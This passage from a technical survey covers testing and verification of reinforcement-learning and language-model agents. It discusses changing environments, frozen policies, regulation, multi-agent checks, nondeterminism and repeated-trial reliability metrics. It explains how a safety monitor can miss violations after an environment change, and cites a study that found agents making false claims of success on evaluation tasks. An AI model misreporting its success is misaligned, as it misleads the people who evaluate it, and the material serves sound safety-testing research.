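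Suppose the Cart-Pole motor gets weaker. The agent's network doesn't change, so it outputs the same action values for any given observation, and the monitor puts the state in the same group as before, even though the cart is now harder to stop. A pattern that used to end safely might now end with the cart over the border. The monitor may still raise an alarm, because a weaker motor also alters the cart's path and may take it through groups that the monitor associates with danger. But the alarm could come later than before, or not at all.

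A change may also produce groups that never appeared in the training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when this happens, but chose to ignore the unfamiliar groups because they were rare in the experiments and predictions remained accurate without them. Ignoring them is reasonable in a stationary environment. After a change, however, a sudden increase in unfamiliar groups could be the clearest sign that the monitor's training data is out of date, and SMARLA would discard that sign.

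The total-variation bound also applies to the monitor, since a violation without an alarm is an event like any other. Even if SMARLA missed no violations in the original environment, a change of 0.001 per step could lead to missed violations in up to 18 percent of 200-step episodes. The reported experiments do not measure how many violations SMARLA misses after a change, because they all used the same environments that supplied the training episodes. NS-Gym would make this easy to measure for Cart-Pole. A tester could make the pole heavier or the pushes weaker, leave the agent and the monitor unchanged, and count the violations that the monitor misses.

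## Frozen policies, continued learning and safety rules

A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change after testing. Nearly every method in the earlier sections relies on one, because a result applies only to the network that produced it. A step-wise proof applies to one set of weights, and 2,995 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent only if the same policy made all of those runs. If the agent learns after each run, each run tests a slightly different policy.

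Assuming a frozen policy is different from assuming a stationary environment. In the formula for the probability of an episode, a frozen policy keeps π the same over time, while a stationary environment keeps P the same. A Cart-Pole agent whose weights stay fixed while its motor wears out has a frozen policy in a changing environment. If an engineer retrains the agent every week and keeps the motor in its original condition, the environment is stationary but the policy isn't frozen. The two assumptions often fail together because a change in the environment is a common reason to retrain.

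A frozen policy can still be stochastic. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) states that a system that has finished learning gives the same outputs for the same inputs and so acts deterministically. This is true of the network's outputs, but if they are probabilities and the agent samples its action from them, the agent still acts randomly. An agent with memory can also change its behaviour as it gathers experience, while its parameters stay fixed.

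### Outdated labels in training logs

Some testing tools save simulator time by learning from a log of the agent's training. The policy was still changing during training, so the log records the behavior of earlier versions.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, measured how much this matters. Their tool, DreamTest, trains a world model, a neural network that imitates both the environment and the agent. The tester gives it a configuration, such as a parking layout. At each step, the model predicts the agent's action, the next observation, the chance that the episode ends there, and whether that ending would be a failure. It then uses its own predictions as the starting point for the next step. The score of one imagined episode is

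score = sum over all steps t of Pr(episode ends at t) × predicted failure at t

Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent chance that the episode ends at step 20, with a failure prediction of 0.9, and a 70 percent chance that it ends at step 40, with a failure prediction of 0.1. The score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes, and the tester runs only the highest-scoring configurations in the real simulator.

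With 50 simulator runs per search, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, compared with 11.2 for the best competing combination. The averages were 12.2 and 6.8 in driving, and 21.5 and 17.6 for the humanoid robot, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant.

Before comparing the tools, Xu and colleagues reran many of the logged configurations with the final agent to see whether the recorded outcomes still held:

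| Task | Configurations rerun | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Failure rate in log | Failure rate, final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

In parking, only 91 outcomes changed, or 2 percent, but failures are rare, so these changes affected most of the logged failures. The failure rates imply that the log recorded about 116 failures among these configurations, and the final agent passed 71 of them, around 60 percent. It failed in about 65 configurations, 20 of which the log listed as passes.

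Some of these changes may not come from learning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes can vary by chance and that labels from a single run are noisy. If chance were the only cause, about as many outcomes should change from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The humanoid results fit this pattern, although real improvements and real forgetting could also have cancelled out. The parking results are far too lopsided to be chance alone. In driving, the final agent failed somewhat more often than the log suggested, so later training doesn't always make an agent safer. Running the final agent twice in every configuration would show how many labels change without any learning.

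For a tester, the most serious consequence is a wrong failure rate. Someone who used the failure rate in the parking log as an estimate for the final agent would have overestimated its failure rate by more than 80 percent. In driving, the same approach would have led to a slight underestimate.

Outdated labels do less harm when the log is used only to guide a search. Xu and colleagues measured how well each tool ranked failures above passes, using a score that equals the failure rate when the ranking is random. On the parking task, DreamTest scored 0.156 against the old labels and 0.120 against the new ones. Random ranking would have scored 0.026 and 0.014, so DreamTest's score rose from about 6 times chance to about 8.5 times. It also had the highest average score on all three tasks with either set of labels. An old log can therefore help testers find likely failures even when it gives a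 poor estimate of how often the agent fails.

Starting a search from logged failures can also make it look more productive than it is. When DreamTest used a genetic algorithm that started from logged driving failures, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed on average, but 33 of those were exact repeats of failures already in the log. Failure counts for other tools that start from logged failures, such as Indago, may also include repeats.

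DreamTest depends on old versions of the policy in another way. During a search, it never queries the real agent but uses an imitation learned from the same training log. This imitation may still make mistakes that the final agent no longer makes. Xu and colleagues plan to query the real policy instead, which would fix this problem but not the outdated failure labels.

### Rechecking only what changed

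In a 2017 paper for NASA, Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that conventional verification assumes a fixed program, so any change an agent learns in operation can invalidate earlier results. To save work, they suggest verifying the agent once and then rechecking only the parts that change.

One example is an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift from the car's speed, engine speed and current gear. One requirement is that it never shifts down from first gear. The agent uses basic Q-learning, which can store a separate value for each action in each state. If an update changes the values for one state, a checker needs to look only at that state.

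This doesn't carry over to deep reinforcement learning. The network uses the same weights for all states, so an update based on one experience can change the agent's action in states that it hasn't visited for months. A checker would first have to find where the policy has changed, which may be as hard as verifying it again.

Van Wesel and Goodloe also propose a runtime check that intercepts forbidden actions and makes the agent choose again. The check doesn't depend on the network, so it stays valid however much the policy changes. It works well for a rule like "never shift down from first gear", but less well for a requirement about consequences, such as keeping the engine below 6,000 revolutions per minute, because the checker then has to predict what each action will do.

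The check also helps with exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best, so continued learning often makes the policy stochastic as well. A controller that makes ten decisions per second and tries a random action once in every 10,000 decisions will take between three and four random actions per hour on average.

If both versions of a policy are deterministic, a tester can work out which old tests need repeating without running the simulator:

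1. Take the recorded observations from an old test episode and feed them to the new network.
2. If the new network picks the same action at every step, keep the old result. The first action is the same, so it leads to the same next state, and so on to the end.
3. If the actions differ at some step, run the new agent from that point.

This would take about 860,000 network evaluations for the 6,941 Cart-Pole episodes in the STARLA budget, at an average of 124 steps each. A network this small would run them quickly.

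The shortcut requires a repeatable simulator, and an agent with memory has to process each episode from the beginning. The shortcut works best with discrete actions. An update to a steering policy usually changes almost every angle slightly, so nearly every episode would need another run. If engineers used the old tests to retrain the agent, they need new configurations to get a fair estimate of the new failure rate.

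### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the clearest official demand for a frozen model. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers only models that learn before approval and are "frozen" when approved, and excludes learning in operation. EASA's first guidance had the same limit, as the agency's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, explained in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*.

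However, Issue 02 also excludes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish that a frozen reinforcement learning agent would be acceptable. Even for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA initially rules out the most critical functions. Developers of a learned flight controller can't use this guidance to justify a testing method's restrictions, because it gives them no complete route to approval.

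One chapter applies to every type of learning, including reinforcement learning. It requires the developer to define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work. These include weather, geography and ranges for operating parameters. One range can depend on another; for example, the permitted speed might depend on altitude. The developer must also describe scenarios in which the system isn't working properly.

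None of this makes the environment stationary, because parts can wear out within those limits. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says regulators should ask about the detection of declining performance and data drift after deployment, so it evidently expects conditions to change.

EASA has since started to address reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, which it published on 3 June 2026 and kept open for comments until 12 August. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the additions, along with systems that operate with no human present, but doesn't mention learning in operation.

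Binding rules are further behind. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments and planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

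Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, at Delft University of Technology, conclude that developers have no adequate way to show that reinforcement learning meets air transport rules. They propose new certification requirements for it.

### Rules that allow for change

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024 that separates learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI stays fixed after training, while learning AI keeps changing in operation. A reinforcement learning agent can be either, because the distinction depends on when the system learns, not how. An agent that trains in a simulator and then stays fixed is learned AI, and one that updates itself during flights is learning AI. The roadmap sets out the FAA's approach and isn't a certification rule, so it doesn't prohibit learning AI.

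The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, allows high-risk systems to continue learning after release. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. This matters for reinforcement learning because an agent's actions determine what data it collects. A delivery robot that wrongly learns to avoid a certain street will gather no more evidence about that street.

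Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the law. A change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The developer therefore has to describe how the system and its performance may change, and a general statement that the agent will keep improving wouldn't be enough.

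These articles don't apply directly to products such as aircraft or cars, which the Act regulates mainly through existing sector laws. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA proposed its specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains the provision on feedback loops, but the provision on changes determined in advance is in Section 5. Aviation rules therefore have to take account of the risks of continued learning, but the exemption for planned changes doesn't automatically apply to aviation.

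The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, most requirements for high-risk AI were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by existing safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for updates. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

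- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A manufacturer that follows an approved plan doesn't need a new marketing submission for each change the plan covers. For example, the maker of an agent that recommends insulin doses might plan to retrain it for a new glucose sensor and release the new version only if it passes specified tests. The manufacturer still has to retest the agent. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, so it doesn't require a person to install each update.

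### Which restrictions the rules require

The table compares the four restrictions from the earlier sections, and the frozen policy, with the provisions described above.

| Restriction | Do these provisions require it? | How it helps with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Short state vectors | No, they are silent | A few numbers make the operating conditions easier to define |
| Discrete actions | No, they are silent | A runtime check can compare each action with a list |
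| Deterministic policy | No, they are silent | Engineers can replay decisions more easily |
| Stationary environment | No, and EASA expects monitoring for change | Old test results stay valid for longer |
| Frozen policy | EASA's Issue 02 requires it; the AI Act and the FDA allow planned changes | One set of results covers every copy until the next release |

EASA's guidance covers more than short state vectors, since one of its worked examples is a landing system that uses camera images. On determinism, van Wesel and Goodloe describe predictable behaviour as a conservative engineering practice that makes verification easier. This is a practical reason to avoid randomised actions, but it doesn't show that a rule prohibits them.

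Requiring reproducible evidence is different from requiring deterministic action. EASA wants systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A stochastic agent can meet both requirements if it records its observations and random draws. Making the agent deterministic does not guarantee reproducible evidence, since a driving simulator, for example, may give different results on each run.

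Statistical evidence can also be reproducible even when individual runs aren't. Suppose one laboratory runs a stochastic agent 10,000 times and sees 12 failures, and another sees 9. The first result gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 0.06 to 0.21 percent, and the second laboratory's rate of 0.09 percent falls within it. The AI Act allows for such evidence, because it requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

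### The case for updates and the cost of retesting

A frozen policy keeps its faults. Retraining can remove many of them, as it did for Pang and colleagues' aircraft network, so a rule that made updates impractical could leave a more dangerous policy in use.

Updates can also help an agent handle conditions its developers didn't foresee. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that safety-critical systems often rely on trained people when the automation can't cope. If an agent replaces those people, it has to make decisions at least as safe as theirs, even in unpredictable circumstances. Training the agent before release gives it a good starting point, and letting it continue learning afterwards allows it to adapt to its environment.

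But every updated version of the agent needs its own test episodes. If one frozen policy completed 6,941 Cart-Pole episodes without a failure, each with a new configuration, the tester could rule out an average failure rate above about 0.04 percent. If the agent changes every month and the tester divides the same number of episodes among 12 versions, each version gets 578. Even if every episode passes, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 0.5 percent for each version.

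A slow simulator makes frequent updates much harder to test. One of the CARLA driving systems described earlier takes 5.6 minutes per run, so 2,995 runs would take nearly 12 days on one machine. An engineer with one machine could retest a monthly update to this standard, but not a weekly one.

Frequent updates also give unsafe versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that fails in 0.1 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. If all 12 monthly versions were this unsafe, the chance that at least one passed would be 46 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent for the whole year, the tester would need 5,478 runs without a failure per version, or about 21 days of simulation each month.

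Tools that learn from training logs also take time to update. Training one DreamTest world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour, and the strongest version uses ten, so training them one after another takes between 3 and 10 hours. Xu and colleagues say this training is needed only once per agent, but a retrained agent may need a new set of models because the old ones imitate its earlier behaviour.

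Developers can avoid many of these problems by collecting data in operation, retraining the agent separately and releasing each new version only after testing. The policy then stays frozen between releases, so the methods in the earlier sections still apply to each version. This works for gradual wear or a newly discovered fault, but not for a sudden change during an episode. To handle sudden changes, engineers could add a fixed, separately verified backup controller.

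## Multi-agent systems and language-model agents

Some agents violate several scope restrictions at once. A warehouse robot that shares its floor with other learning robots has a changing environment, and often a memory and a stochastic policy. A language model that books flights reads and writes free text, samples its words at random and works on websites that other people redesign. Testers of such agents need to know whether the losses of coverage from each violated restriction add up or multiply.

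### Learning teammates and non-stationary environments

In a multi-agent system, the next state depends on everyone's actions. With two agents, the transition probabilities are P(s, a₁, a₂, s′). Agent 1 chooses only a₁, so agent 2 is effectively part of its environment:

P₁(s, a₁, s′) = sum over all actions a₂ of π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s, a₁, a₂, s′)

If agent 2 keeps learning, π₂ changes, and so does P₁, even though P stays fixed. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and robot 2 waits 99 percent of the time. If robot 1 goes, it has a 1 percent chance of a collision. After another week of training, robot 2 waits only 90 percent of the time, so the same move by robot 1 has a 10 percent chance of a collision, even though robot 1 and the building haven't changed.

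Freezing every agent's policy makes the environment stationary again for each of them, provided the state includes any memories they have. But updating one agent then changes the environment for all the others, so a test result applies to the particular combination of versions tested. If ten robots with different roles can each run the old or the new software, there are 1,024 combinations.

Small changes also add up across a team. If ten agents choose their actions independently and an update changes each one's action probabilities by at most 0.001 in total variation distance, the team's joint action probabilities change by at most about 0.01 per step. Under the bound from the section on changing environments, the failure probability could then rise by up to 86 percentage points over 200 steps, compared with 18 if only one agent changes.

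### A collision that no single decision explains

Marzari and colleagues define verification for cooperative teams in which each agent acts on its own observation and memory. A team violates the safety property if at least one agent has a feasible memory state that, combined with its observation, would make its policy produce an unsafe output.

This definition keeps verification manageable because a verifier can check ten agents separately and in parallel. It suits a property such as "no robot drives forward when a wall is directly ahead", which a single robot can violate on its own.

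The check doesn't suit the doorway, because the danger there depends on both robots' actions together, and they collide only if both go. If Y contains "go", the check flags any robot that ever enters the doorway when another is approaching, so a team passes only if both robots always wait. If Y doesn't contain "go", the check passes a team whose robots both go at once.

A definition that covers this case would need a set of unsafe combinations of actions. The team would violate the property if some jointly feasible combination of memory states, meaning one that can occur in a run, led to an unsafe combination of actions. Suppose each robot remembers whether it reached the door first, and goes only if it did. Each robot has a feasible memory state that leads to "go", but no run puts both robots in that state together unless they tie. A verifier that freely combined the individual memory states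 would therefore report an impossible collision.

Marzari and colleagues leave open when agent-by-agent checks are enough to guarantee the safety of a team. They are enough if engineers can turn the joint property into a requirement on one agent. For example, an engineer could require robot 2 to wait whenever robot 1 is near the door, and prove that robot 2 always does. The collision is then impossible whatever robot 1 does. However, engineers must find such a rule for every dangerous interaction, and the rule may slow the team down.

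### Joint actions and joint states

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions at every step. If a tester treated the team as a single agent, STARLA's grouping rule would need a value for each joint action. The humanoid robot's joints present the same problem.

A deterministic team of ten agents takes only one joint action in each state, so a test episode just has to run ten policies. The large number of possible joint actions matters if the agents choose at random, or if a verifier has to allow for anything the teammates might do.

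The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. One robot on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 possible positions, two have 10,000 and three have a million, if robots can share a cell. Three robots would exceed the largest model in Gross and Spieker's experiments with stochastic policies, which had 40,960 states. Testing remains feasible for much larger teams because an episode visits only a few of these states, but the number of possible starting configurations grows just as fast.

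Testers can reduce the search by concentrating on a few agents. RTCA, a method from Gross and colleagues, uses an evolutionary search to find the most critical agents in a team, then corrupts only those agents' observations.

### Gimitest

Gimitest, a testing tool by Gross and colleagues, supports single agents and multiple agents that act in turn or simultaneously. Testers can run their own code before and after each simulator step. Before the step, this code can change the environment's settings and run a check. Afterwards, it can run another check, then change the settings or the agent's next observation.

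Gross and colleagues demonstrate the tool on five tasks:

| Task | Agents | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | One | Search for initial pushes that lead to a crash or send the craft out of view | Most pushes were safe; random testing found the most danger in pushes down and to the right |
| Mountain Car | One | Alter the observation after each action to change the agent's decision | Most alterations that worked came near the start or while the car was building momentum |
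| Cart-Pole | One | Compare each starting state with an easier one | Over 100 cases where the agent passed the harder test and failed the easier one |
| Connect Four | Two, in turn | Vary the first player's opening column | The second player always won after four of the seven openings and lost after the other three |
| Waterworld | Several, at once | Vary the amounts of food and poison | The agents rarely collected more than 8 points |

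The Cart-Pole test is an example of metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of related cases compare as they should. This helps when the right result for a single case is unknown, but the tester has to be right about which case is easier. Gross and colleagues reduced the pole's initial tilt to make the task easier. If the pole leans left and is already swinging right, a smaller tilt leaves the agent less room to stop the swing, so some of the 100 cases may not be bugs.

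The Connect Four result depends on the opponent. Gross and colleagues varied the opening move but used one trained policy for the first player. Against a stronger opponent, the second player might lose some of the games it won.

In another demonstration, the language model GPT-4 read the source code of Cart-Pole, identified settings such as gravity, and wrote tests that changed them. GPT-4 helped the tester, and none of the agents under test was a language model.

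Gimitest doesn't yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues haven't studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA. It also can't remove the restrictions of methods plugged into it, so STARLA, for example, would still need a finite list of actions.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer or carries out a whole task, and training makes text that earned a high reward more likely. An agent built on a language model can also write tool calls, which are commands for other software, and read the results.

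How well a language-model agent fits the earlier definitions depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, the action set is finite. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so the environment is known and deterministic until the agent calls a tool. But a task can take thousands of these steps, and few safety properties concern a single token.

If each complete message or tool call is an action, an engineer can write useful properties, such as "never refund more than the ticket price". But this creates far too many actions for any method that has to enumerate them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

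The input is just as varied, and it may include images. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, compared with 28,224 for an Atari agent. The network itself is also hard to verify with existing tools. Marzari and colleagues explain that language models' attention layers and softmax functions break the piecewise-linear assumptions behind many of these tools, and that the history varies in length. Testing is easier in one respect than with a recurrent policy, because testers can read, save and restore the memory of an agent that keeps its history as text.

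For a language-model agent, rewording an instruction is the closest equivalent to adding noise to a sensor reading. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models five paraphrases of each task. This is also metamorphic testing, since a customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". Many of the models were sensitive to the wording, although the newest were somewhat less so.

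The software that these agents use also changes. Rabanser and colleagues mention database migrations, new data formats and updated tools. They imitated such changes by renaming parameters, altering date formats and, in a separate test, making tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Most models did nearly as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating evaluations over time to detect whether an agent becomes less reliable as its software changes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, reworded instructions and tool faults, including changes to the structure of the data.

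The runtime check that van Wesel and Goodloe proposed works well for some language-model agents. If the agent can issue refunds only through one tool, a few lines of ordinary code can block any refund above a limit, however the agent words its request. The check works less well for an agent with a command line, because the agent can delete the same file in dozens of ways.

### Model checking on small tasks

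Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, made language models small enough to verify by restricting the task. Their method works as follows:

1. Turn the current state into a prompt that describes the task and asks for one action from a short list.
2. Send the prompt to the language model, with a fixed random seed, and extract the action from its answer. If the answer contains no valid action, use a default.
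3. Repeat this for every state that the agent could reach, then calculate the exact probability of failure with Storm, as in Gross and Spieker's earlier method.

They applied it to five language models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with agents trained by deep Q-learning. In Frozen Lake, the agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways.

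| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake agent falls into water | Stock trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. The verifier found only 4 reachable states and 10 transitions, exactly what a policy that always answers "up" would produce. Such an agent would slide back and forth along the top row forever without falling into a hole or reaching the goal. To notice this, an engineer would also need to check that the agent reaches the goal.

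These models were small, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the much stronger models now in use, but the running times are more informative. Verifying DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took over four hours on Frozen Lake's 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Three of the other models took between 3 and 14 seconds.

The proofs hold for one prompt, one seed and an agent with no memory of earlier steps. With another seed, the model might choose differently in any state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb suggest that access to the token probabilities might allow exact verification of the stochastic policy, as Gross and Spieker did for ordinary networks. That would be simple for a model that answers with a single word. If the model reasons first, the probability of an action is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, so in practice a tester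 would have to estimate it by sampling.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats the generated text itself as a Markov chain and applies model checking to it. The chain has to stay very small, because even keeping only the five most likely tokens at each step would allow about 95 trillion different 20-token texts.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how random a language model's choices are. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. This should make the policy deterministic, but the same input often still produces different outputs.

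Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the large language model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can then produce slightly different scores when the server is busier. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest, and all the text after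 it may change too.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model gave different answers across the combinations to more than 90 percent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. With 32-bit numbers, the share fell to 2.2 percent. On a set of 30 harder problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or nearly three problems.

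The two groups disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the operations in a language model's normal use give identical results when the whole batch is identical, and that the cause is varying batch size. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues can't show that threads are the cause, because they deliberately changed the batch size and hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's fix is strong evidence for its own account. When its researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

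Repeatable runs take longer and can use more memory. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. Yuan and colleagues report that using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles both memory use and running time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable option for SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers.

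*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws but not the rounding, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee repeatable output. A tester who rents a model over the internet usually controls neither the hardware nor the batch size, so it is safest to treat the agent as stochastic even at temperature zero. The probabilities could also shift with the server's load, so the agent might behave slightly differently in tests at night than in use at midday, although no source measures this.

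### Success across repeated trials

Since exact repeatability is rare, researchers increasingly run language-model agents several times on each task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compare three common measures. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p:

- pass@1 = p, the chance that one attempt succeeds
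- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed

Suppose agent A always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 50 percent chance of success on every task. Both have an average pass@1 of 50 percent. With five attempts, A scores 50 percent on both pass@5 and pass^5, while B scores 97 percent on pass@5 and 3 percent on pass^5. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. For an agent that issues refunds without supervision, pass^k is much more relevant, because a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake.

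Language-model agents vary a good deal between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, so a reported improvement of two points may be chance. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences grew into different strategies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents that ran each pairing 52 times on a single task, points out that deep reinforcement learning had the same problem years earlier.

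Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 46 percent of tasks changed between pass, partial success and failure across runs. They also checked whether recorded passes were genuine by rerunning the grader, tracing where the answers came from and looking for false claims of success. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived these checks and were stable across runs, so repeating a test helps only if its oracle is sound.

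Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times. They scored consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs, and averaged this over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But five runs are so few that an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, even though its true consistency is zero. Five successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 45 percent, by the formula for repeat runs given earlier.

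Milletarì and Kundu show how to divide a budget between more tasks and more attempts. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + v / N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and v is the average of p(1 − p). Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on half of all tasks and a 50 percent chance on the rest, so τ² = 0.04 and v = 0.17. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives 1.4 points for the same number of runs. Even unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would leave an error of 2 points, because they reveal nothing about tasks outside the sample. But single attempts can't show which tasks the agent does unreliably.

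### Whether the losses add up or multiply

If an agent violates even one of a method's restrictions, the method can't be used on it. The table shows the restrictions a tester would have to impose on a language-model agent before using the older methods.

| Method | Artificial restrictions | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Short list of actions, no history, fixed seed or known action probabilities, complete model of the task | Exact failure probability for that task and prompt |
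| STARLA | Short list of actions with a value for each, repeatable outputs, a simulator that can restore states | Failures found, with rules that describe them |
| Search over configurations | A private copy of the website or software whose contents the tester can set | Failures found |
| Repeated random runs | Tasks drawn from expected use, an environment that stays as it was | Average failure rate, with a margin of error |

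For the remaining methods, the number of runs needed depends on the claim. Suppose a tester wants to exclude a failure rate of 1 percent separately for each configuration. A stochastic agent then needs 299 clean runs per configuration. If the tester also wants a separate result for each of ten versions of the website, each configuration needs 2,990 runs. If the agent changes every month and the tests are repeated each time, that becomes 35,880 runs a year. The STARLA budget of 6,941 episodes wouldn't cover one configuration for a year.

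If both the agent and the website behave randomly, 299 clean runs are still enough, because each run samples both. The same is true of configurations and website versions if the tester needs only an average failure rate and draws a new combination for every run. Monthly updates to the agent would then require 3,588 clean runs a year, which is within the budget of 6,941.
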